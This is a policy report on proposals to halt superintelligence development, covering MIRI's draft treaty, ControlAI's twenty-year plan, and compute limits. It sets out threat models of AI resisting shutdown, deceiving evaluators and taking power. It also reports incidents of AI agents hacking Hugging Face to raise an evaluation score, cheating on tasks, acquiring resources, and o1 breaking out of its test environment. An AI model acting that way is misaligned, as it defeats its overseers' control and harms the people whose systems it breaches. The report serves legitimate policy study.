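# The case for halting superintelligence for decades or longer

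## What kind of halt is meant, and how does it differ from a pause?

A halt to superintelligence is a proposed agreement among governments to ban work that leads to AI more capable than people at every kind of thinking, and to enforce the ban on companies and on each other. People could keep using existing AI, as well as narrow systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The best-known proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have worked on the technical side of the problem for about two decades, and from ControlAI, a campaign group with a plan called *A Narrow Path*. Both propose a halt that could last for decades, whereas many other people, including some heads of AI companies, now want development to slow down.

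*Superintelligence*, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across all of those tasks. In *The Problem* (2024), a statement of its position, MIRI predicts that superintelligence will follow soon after AGI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, a developer can add processors to a machine far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain, and an AI that does AI research can work on its own successor. If MIRI is right about this, a halt has to begin well before anyone builds superintelligence, and probably before anyone builds AGI.

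*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. In training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs score well. Developers then test the model to find out how it behaves. *Frontier training* means training the most capable general models of the day. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Frontier training requires warehouses full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, so proposals for a halt tend to set their limits in training compute.

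The case for a halt rests on the claim that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike most engineering failures, would leave nobody able to learn from it. MIRI argues that a system able to carry out long, difficult projects must keep steering toward its goal when obstacles appear. For almost any goal, a shutdown or a change of goal makes success less likely, so a capable enough system with the wrong goal will tend to resist both, even without a survival instinct. If it were better than people at technology and strategy, its resistance would succeed. In MIRI's view, tests on weaker systems cannot rule this out, because good behaviour from a system with no real chance of taking power doesn't show how a system with that chance would act, and a deceptive system waiting for its chance would also behave well. Developers would therefore have to get the goal right in the first system with a real chance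 of taking power.

MIRI's research leaders put the likelihood of human extinction at over 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has similar worries, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small.

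### Four policies under one word

People use "pause" for policies that have little in common. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" its next pretraining run (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model). StanislavKrym (2026) reported this on LessWrong as a pause, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, although Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. This section distinguishes four policies.

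A *fixed-term halt* lasts for a stated period, after which work may resume whatever anyone has learned in the meantime, unless governments agree to renew the halt. *A Narrow Path* proposes a halt of twenty years. A famous shorter proposal is the open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It called for six months in which nobody would train a model larger than GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that month. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that this did not mean banning AI research in general or withdrawing systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The six months ended that September without any agreement to pause.

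An *indefinite halt* ends when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date, so it need not be permanent. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so and survive. Such a halt could last three years or sixty. Judging when the conditions hold would be difficult, because whoever decides will be under pressure from people with a great deal to gain from either answer.

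A *permanent ban* has no condition for ending it. The clearest current example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, reported in September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The pause would then lift even if no one had solved alignment. A later Congress could repeal the whole law, including the permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, made the more limited claim that such a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

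In a *slowdown*, which is what Amodei wants, development continues at a lower speed. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same term. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own proposal for slow, internationally supervised development, called Plan A. The group defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Read literally, that definition also covers a twenty-year halt, so readers can't tell from the word alone which policy someone supports.

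Halts also vary in scope. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, is no longer asking for a six-month pause. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Licensing and legal liability would cover the rest. Amodei also targets recursive self-improvement but demands less, proposing speed limits to prevent the "full" form. In this report, a halt means an enforced stop to all work that advances general AI toward superintelligence, and neither proposal goes that far.

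Building the ability to halt is also different from deciding to halt. MIRI most urgently wants governments to build what it calls an off switch. They would track the relevant chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, urges the American national security community to build this capability and prepare for international agreements. A government could take all these steps before deciding whether to halt. MIRI is counting on that, since an off switch would also be useful in smaller emergencies and might win support that a full ban would not.

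### From six weeks to no end date

In order of length, the main proposals are these:

- At least six weeks: Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run, from November 2026 to January 2027.
- Six months: the Future of Life Institute's letter of 2023.
- About a decade: Plan A.
- Twenty years: *A Narrow Path*.
- "Potentially decades": MIRI's draft of an international agreement.
- No end date: MIRI's position in *The Problem*, where only a scientific consensus would end the halt, and the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, which has no exit.

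Twenty years is more than 170 times as long as six weeks, and the entries also differ in what they stop. Anthropic held back one training run while its competitors carried on. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of how far the delay might set Anthropic back, but a poor measure of how much research the world can do in six weeks. Plan A spreads development across its decade and does not stop it.

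Much of the variation in proposed lengths comes from different ideas of what the time is for. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model, and a company can make some progress on both in weeks. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In his view, the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's researchers think the field lacks even a theory connecting how a superintelligence behaves in training with how it behaves once it has real power, and that a year or two of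 experiments on present models would not come close to supplying one.

### "Must last decades" and "might have to"

The phrase "a halt of decades" can express two claims. One is that a halt *must* last decades because no shorter period will be enough. This is a strong forecast about research, and solving alignment sooner would refute it. Anyone who makes it needs grounds for thinking that alignment cannot be solved in five or ten years, even with many more people and much better tools.

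The other claim, that a halt *might have to* last decades, needs much less support. Someone who thinks alignment has an even chance of being solved within ten years should reject the first claim but can still accept the second, because they think alignment is equally likely to remain unsolved. If mistakes with superintelligence are irreversible, it would be reckless to adopt a halt that expires on schedule even if alignment is still unsolved.

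Anyone convinced that a halt must last decades can write a long fixed term into a treaty and lose little by it. If a halt only may need to last that long, there is reason to prefer exit conditions, so that it ends early if the research goes well. Enforcement has to be capable of lasting for decades in both cases, so the objection that no halt could survive that long applies to both. The expected loss from waiting is lower in the second case because the halt might turn out to be short.

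MIRI's wording falls between the two. MIRI says that survival "will likely require" a long delay and that its researchers "could easily see" the work taking multiple generations of researchers. The first phrase is a tentative forecast, and the second states a possibility. Critics often respond as though MIRI had claimed to know that decades are necessary, and some supporters talk as though it had shown this.

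### The political position in late 2026

No halt is in force anywhere, but governments and companies now routinely discuss slowing down. Much of this change dates from the summer, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for pacing.

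In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks about an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The last proposal is the closest any of these initiatives comes to a trigger for a halt, but it obliges states only to explore the idea. Neither the United States nor China signed. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

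Washington's approach is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti. In November, six governments, including Canada and France, joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*).

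A worldwide halt would depend above all on the United States and China, whose agreements so far are modest. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that their September summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for talks in November, but no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that will work.

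## What has MIRI asked for, and how long does it expect a halt to last?

Since 2023, MIRI has asked for a halt with no end date, and it wants governments to prepare for one that lasts decades. Its view of the length has hardly changed, but its plans for carrying out the halt have grown from a few paragraphs in a magazine into a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment instead. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that a research push begun three years earlier had largely failed. So the demand for a halt comes from people who spent years looking for a technical solution and lost hope of finding one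 in time.

### A figure of thirty years

In his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. The article appeared in March 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for a six-month pause.

More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023. He roughly estimated that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". That would be at least thirty years, compared with the letter's six months.

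The comparison makes decades plausible, but the thirty years is not a forecast. A large, well-funded effort on alignment might go faster, since for long stretches of AI's history the field was small and computers were weak. It might also go slower, because AI researchers could build something, watch it fail and try again, whereas Yudkowsky's main point is that nobody gets a second try with a superintelligence.

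In the article, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute used to train any AI system, and lower the cap each year because better methods get more out of the same compute. These rules would apply to governments and militaries too. He would have allowed, at most, systems trained only on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, and he was willing to drop that exception if it complicated matters. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

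One reader replied to Yudkowsky on LessWrong that nobody could get a thirty-year delay, so the argument implied that everyone was doomed regardless. Yudkowsky had been close to that view himself, writing in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI changed its mind because politicians and ordinary readers, responding to ChatGPT and to articles like Yudkowsky's, took the danger more seriously than the institute had expected.

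MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its stated goal was an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people's knowledge, and their justified confidence in it, had changed drastically. It set no end date for the halt. In a poll the previous autumn, the median MIRI researcher had expected AGI in nine years. Yudkowsky's estimate for the safety work was thirty years, so the institute stopped hoping that research alone would be quick enough.

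*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gives the institute's objective as "Shut it Down" and does not specify a duration. MIRI chose to be blunt because it expected the usual political bargaining to weaken a strong law until it was useless. It also made a smaller request, that governments and companies install an off switch in case they later decide to use it.

In a footnote to the same plan, MIRI wrote that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human systems. Unlike those who want a permanent ban, MIRI wants these systems built, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

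### Four trajectories

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. MIRI favours *Off Switch and Halt*, in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and at some point use it. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. *Light-Touch* is roughly the present arrangement, with companies making the important decisions. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, rival states hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far.

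MIRI rated each trajectory for four dangers, including "bad lock-in," a harmful situation that nobody can later undo, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

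MIRI thinks the National Project fails even if the United States wins the race. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper argues that a country which built superintelligence before anyone could align it would gain no lasting advantage, because power would pass to the AI systems. Light-Touch does nothing about that danger either, and it probably leads companies to release very capable models that anyone can download. MIRI doubts that better defences would make up for this, since biological weapons, for example, are easier to make than to defend against.

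Threat of Sabotage comes closest to being acceptable, because it would at least slow development. But it works only while each state can see what the others are building and can sabotage it in time. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training requires many thousands of chips, but MIRI warns that this could change. States might also build dangerous systems for ordinary economic reasons rather than to gain an advantage over a rival. Sabotage could also start a war.

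These ratings are MIRI's judgements, and they assume that the halt works. They favour a halt, which scores as well as or better than every alternative on every danger. The strongest objections concern drawbacks that the table's four columns leave out and MIRI lists separately: a halt is difficult to put in place, it delays the benefits of AI, and it is "not a complete strategy". A critic who thinks that governments would fail to enforce a halt, or that the delay would cost too many lives, could agree with every rating and still reject the conclusion.

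The paper gives a similar length to the 2023 article. The halt would continue until researchers had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk, "potentially requiring decades of dedicated research". More mature researchers would then build the technology, cautiously and in coordination. The later summary adds that if an AI disaster alarmed governments, they might agree to a short pause to deal with the immediate danger, and could use that time to set up a long moratorium. MIRI therefore objects to a short pause only if nothing replaces it when it ends.

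That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that made the argument famous. They demand an immediate halt because, they argue, a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. In the online notes to their policy chapter, *Shut It Down*, they ask for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time" but give no number of years. They also call the time such a ban would provide "ultimately finite".

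Yudkowsky and Soares expect even an indefinite halt to end at some point, possibly before alignment researchers finish their work. They therefore think people would need to use the time for something that leaves them better able to cope afterwards. They would prefer to use it to make humans more intelligent.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Two months after the book came out, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who wrote it, present the treaty as a goal for governments and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

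The United States and China would lead the halt. They would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and update the definitions. Other countries would join later, some to gain security and access to AI infrastructure and some under pressure. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because they are ahead in AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

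The central rules limit training compute:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report their code, data and expected compute, get approval, and let inspectors monitor the run. The inspectors can stop it if the results alarm them.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans training.

The definitions in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement include a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that improves an existing model. Without such a limit, a developer could keep improving a large model from before the halt.

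These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the agreement's ceiling. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, and about thirty models had done so by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. They also expected that by the time any agreement came into force, better methods would make a model trained at the ceiling more capable than a 2025 model of the same size.

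Inspectors can't enforce a limit on compute without knowing where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, would therefore have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. The limit is set there because such a small cluster could breach the outright ban only very slowly, though it could break the reporting rule fairly easily. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Running at half that speed, sixteen of them would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

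Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors would watch the factories. A site would have to close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

The agreement would also restrict research, though Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training methods for general AI, better AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for officials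 to interview. One precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop self-driving cars, tools for medical diagnosis and systems for industrial automation. The technical body could authorise specialised training runs for medicine or safety. Household computers fall far below the limits. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

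If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused state would have five days to respond. The Council could then order closer monitoring, require the state to surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. A separate article covers any state or group that tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. It permits targeted cyber or military action against the facility doing the work, but only as a last resort. An attacker would have to limit harm to others, explain its reasons publicly, and stop once the work had stopped. These conditions are stricter than any in Yudkowsky's article, which makes the same threat.

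The draft contains no expiry date. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but a fundamental change would need the consent of every Council member. If the United States wanted to relax the ban and China did not, the ban would stand. But either country could leave by giving twelve months' notice. During that year, the other members could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and that country would have to cooperate. A thirty-year halt would therefore depend on both governments choosing to stay in.

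### Why the draft allows for decades

Scher and colleagues write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. Because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, they argue that governments should prepare for a long halt in case the work turns out to be slow. Leaders could end the halt early if they later concluded that a shorter one would do.

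MIRI argues only that a halt *might have to* last decades. It considers underestimating the length more dangerous than overestimating it. A government that prepares for thirty years and needs only eight has built more machinery than it had to. If it prepares for five and needs thirty, it has to renegotiate a treaty just as companies and rival states are getting ready to resume development, which could be fatal if the renegotiation fails.

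If five years would remove a substantial part of the risk, the case for each further year depends on how much risk is left. But the authors don't estimate either amount, and they leave it to political leaders to weigh the benefits and dangers of different lengths. One reader might think five years would cut the risk from 50% to 1%, while another might think it would cut it only to 30%. Both could accept the answer as written and want very different treaties.

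Scher and colleagues also argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would still want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI, and the concentration of power among whoever controls it. This would be a reason for some halt even for people who do not share MIRI's fears about misalignment, though it gives little support to a halt lasting decades.

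MIRI also thinks the halt might not last as long as needed. In its view, leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. The length of the halt would then depend on how well inspectors could find such projects, whatever the state of alignment research.

### MIRI's position in 2026

MIRI sketches a series of steps toward its treaty, which it does not expect governments to adopt all at once. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by counting their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs before negotiating limits that each could verify. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early step, but it does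 not commit either country to the later ones.

MIRI's demand stayed the same through the year. In June, its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) again described a halt as the only one of the four scenarios without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. It also welcomed a statement from Anthropic that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and urged supporters to ask their representatives for an international halt. Anthropic's statement fits the off switch well but does not go as far as MIRI's halt, because a company can want the option of a temporary pause and still think that decades would be far too long.

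In September, on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face, and how swarms of agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. These events are evidence that companies already have trouble controlling their systems, which bears mainly on how soon a halt should begin. They are little help in estimating whether solving the problem would take five years or fifty.

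Soares drew some hope from the same events. He said in a podcast that the attack on Hugging Face had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Asked what he would fund with unlimited money, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

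That is closer to Yudkowsky's article than to the draft treaty, which would leave existing chips running under inspection. Scher and colleagues had considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories. They wrote that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others much longer to react. They chose the milder version to keep the benefits of existing AI and to make agreement more likely, but this makes their halt depend more heavily on inspectors noticing a violation quickly.

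In the same interview, Soares put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. He does not think this is inevitable, and Gioino quotes him as saying he is doing everything he can to stop it. If he is right about the decade, and Yudkowsky was roughly right in 2023 that the safety work could take thirty years, then extra effort on alignment could not finish the work in time while development continued. Both estimates are informal, and the case for a halt lasting decades depends much more on Yudkowsky's.

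## Why does A Narrow Path propose twenty years?

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, proposes twenty years without deriving the number from a calculation. Its lead author, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti, discussed the figure that month in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. When the interviewer asked why he had chosen twenty years and not five or fifty, Miotti answered that the number is "essentially a forcing function".

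According to Miotti, choosing a specific number forced ControlAI to check its own work. Policy proposals are often so vague that nobody can say whether they would succeed. Once ControlAI had written down a number, it had to ask whether all its measures together would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for that long. Miotti compared this to working through a mathematical proof.

Fifteen or thirty years would have served that purpose too. Miotti chose twenty because governments are slow and people tend to underestimate how long large projects take. He thinks governments in a great hurry could build the institutions and lay the scientific foundations in less time, so the figure includes some margin. He also said that people who know how long it takes to build institutions and new sciences tend to think twenty years may be too few, but he offered no evidence for this beyond his own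 impression.

Judging by nuclear history, twenty years seems a reasonable guess for how long the international institutions would take to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, twenty-five years after the first bombs, and by then four more countries had tested their own. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, waiting that long for controls would be too dangerous. ControlAI therefore wants countries to pass bans first and build the international system afterwards.

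Miotti also expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years. He put the upper end at fifteen in case making models bigger stopped improving them enough and progress had to come from better methods. A twenty-year halt would outlast both dates, although Miotti did not give this as a reason for it.

ControlAI's goal is to prevent superintelligence for *at least* twenty years, so the figure is the minimum time its proposed measures should be designed to last, not a date when they should end.

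### Phase 0: national bans

The first phase, which ControlAI calls Safety, consists of laws and regulators that countries could set up immediately. These would limit training compute. Miotti regards compute as only a rough proxy for intelligence, which nobody yet knows how to measure, so ControlAI also proposes rules about what AI systems can do.

One rule forbids AIs from improving other AIs. Miotti argues that systems able to redesign their successors at machine speed would soon escape every other limit in the plan. The rule applies only to "found systems", ControlAI's term for trained models as opposed to hand-written software. Miotti's clearest example of a violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Companies could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips. Courts would have to decide the cases in between, such as an OpenAI researcher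 who asks a language model for help with code.

The dispute over this rule centres on those cases. Miotti acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their own models to speed up their engineers in 2024, and nearly every useful modern AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system. A court that applied the rule strictly would disrupt the companies' daily work, but a lenient one might allow most of what ControlAI is trying to stop.

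Another rule forbids AIs that can break out of the environment their operators confine them to. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI had given o1 a hacking exercise that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of the machine running the exercise, started a new environment there and solved the exercise in it. It never left the server, but it got past one boundary. Under ControlAI's rule, a company that found such an ability in a model would have to remove the ability, contain it or give up the model.

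The rule against "unbounded" AIs is modeled on ordinary engineering. A bridge's designers can work out in advance how many cars it will hold, whereas AI developers sometimes discover a model's capabilities a year after finishing it. ControlAI would require developers to show, before deploying a model, that it lacks any capability regulators consider dangerous, such as helping someone make biological weapons. This is fairly easy for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Miotti thinks developers could do it for general systems too, perhaps by proving that a model had never trained on any chemistry, but he conceded that nobody had yet done so. Regulators who applied the rule strictly could therefore keep many general models off the market until the science improved.

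Companies would also need licences. David Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan, lists separate licences for training, compute and applications in *Preventing Unsafe Superintelligence* (2024), an essay on his blog dw2. If a model outperformed human remote workers on the same tasks, regulators would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold. This would help them catch a breakthrough in methods that made a small model very capable. Regulators could halt training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

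ControlAI would also limit the total computing power of each data centre. A government or company that cheated would first have to smuggle in more chips, and Miotti expects that training a larger model would then take a predictable number of years. Arms-control experts call the equivalent delay for nuclear weapons "breakout time".

### Phases 1 and 2: a treaty and a science

National bans would probably collapse if rival countries carried on. The goal of Phase 1, called Stability, is an international system that countries have reason to stay in. An agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor stocks of computing power and check that members enforced the rules. An executive board similar to the UN Security Council, with vetoes for its permanent members, would sit above the agency.

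An audience member at Wood's webinar objected that vetoes had helped to defeat the 1946 plans for international control of nuclear technology. Robert Whitfield, a panellist who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that governments would agree much sooner to a treaty that kept vetoes. He suggested starting with a treaty just strong enough for Phase 0 and negotiating a tougher one for the long term.

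Members would also share a laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Its staff would work under very strict security and could do more advanced research than private companies were allowed to. Member countries would receive the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe. Miotti hopes this would give governments an alternative to racing on their own, but some frontier work would continue during the twenty years. If MIRI is right that tests on weaker systems cannot show how a more capable one will behave, GUARD's research could cause the disaster the plan is meant to prevent.

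Phase 2, Flourishing, is mainly about science. Miotti compares the study of intelligence today to the study of heat before thermometers. AI researchers do have scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add compute and data. But these are observed patterns without a theory behind them, and nobody can use them to predict at what point a model will persuade people or write code as well as a human. Miotti wants researchers to start with measurements tied to real work, such as how much of a salesperson's job a model can do, and build up to a general theory. Engineers could then find the level at which AI becomes superintelligent and stay below it by a safety margin. They would also specify what each system must never do and try to prove mathematically that it won't, as they already do for some military helicopter software.

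The interviewer doubted that technology develops in this order. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a good theory of them, and made them safer by learning from failures. Miotti agreed that developers can build AI without a theory, and said they already do. But like MIRI, he thinks nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they had a theory that let them calculate the danger.

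Miotti wants Phase 2 to end with "transformative AI" rather than superintelligence. Transformative AI could automate a great deal of work and speed up science but would remain a tool. MIRI, by contrast, wants people to build superintelligence eventually. ControlAI's twenty years are for building institutions and then advancing the science enough to build AI that people can control. They are not an estimate of how long it would take to align a superintelligence, so they can't be compared with Yudkowsky's thirty years as a rival forecast.

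Miotti did not divide the twenty years between the phases. If the treaty took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, the twenty years would be over before Phase 2 began. Whitfield said work on Phase 1 could start before Phase 0 was complete. The schedule looks realistic only if scientists also start work on Phase 2 early.

### Would the measures last that long?

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to find weaknesses in the plan. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined all six Phase 0 policies. According to the summary preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, Giftson criticised vague definitions, technically unsound rules about capabilities and a licensing system that treats some applicants unfairly. Giftson also argued that the plan gives states too little reason to join and doesn't prepare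 for rare, extreme events. The entry recommended oversight that begins in the chip factories and a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but Giftson concluded that even with these changes the plan "won't guarantee the prevention of ASI for 20 years".

Miotti had said that the number was meant to make people check whether the measures would hold for twenty years. Giftson concluded that they would not, though the analysis was a quickly written competition entry and few laws could guarantee anything for that long. The reviewer found the analysis thoughtful and agreed that Phase 0 gives states too little reason to join. ControlAI's main incentives, including GUARD, come only in Phase 1.

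Another weakness is that the plan relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so a treaty that China would sign would probably have to rely more on international inspections, like those the IAEA carries out at Chinese nuclear sites.

### Fixed term or open end

MIRI welcomed the plan's aim but, in its *October 2024 Newsletter*, said it was sceptical of a moratorium lasting a fixed amount of time and preferred an open-ended halt. Miotti's interviewer similarly said that in principle nobody should build superintelligence until the problems are solved, however long that takes. But the interviewer also thought that twenty years gives people something to rally around, and Miotti agreed.

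A fixed term has other political advantages. Governments can plan budgets, research programmes and treaty reviews around twenty years more easily than around "until it is safe". Some legislators who would never vote for an open-ended ban might accept one that left the decision to their successors after twenty years. Companies and investors would also know when the rules might change.

The term could run out before the science is ready. If an extension needed the approval of the executive board ControlAI proposes, a single permanent member could end the halt by vetoing the extension, whereas a veto under MIRI's draft treaty would keep the ban in place. A known end date would also encourage companies and states to stockpile chips and plan training runs for the day the halt expires, which could turn the last years of the term into a race.

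ControlAI could avoid much of this by treating twenty years as a minimum. The halt would continue after year twenty until certain conditions were met, and governments would still have their planning horizon. But if researchers succeeded in eight years, everyone would have to wait another twelve.

Wood proposes tying the rules to progress in the science of intelligence. Governments would begin with restrictions like those in Phase 0 and agree from the start that these might change. They would stop all significant improvements to AI if the science went badly, and could let one international organisation build superintelligence if it went well. This would remove the risk of the rules expiring on a fixed date, though governments would still have to agree on how well the science was going.

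### A ban without a number

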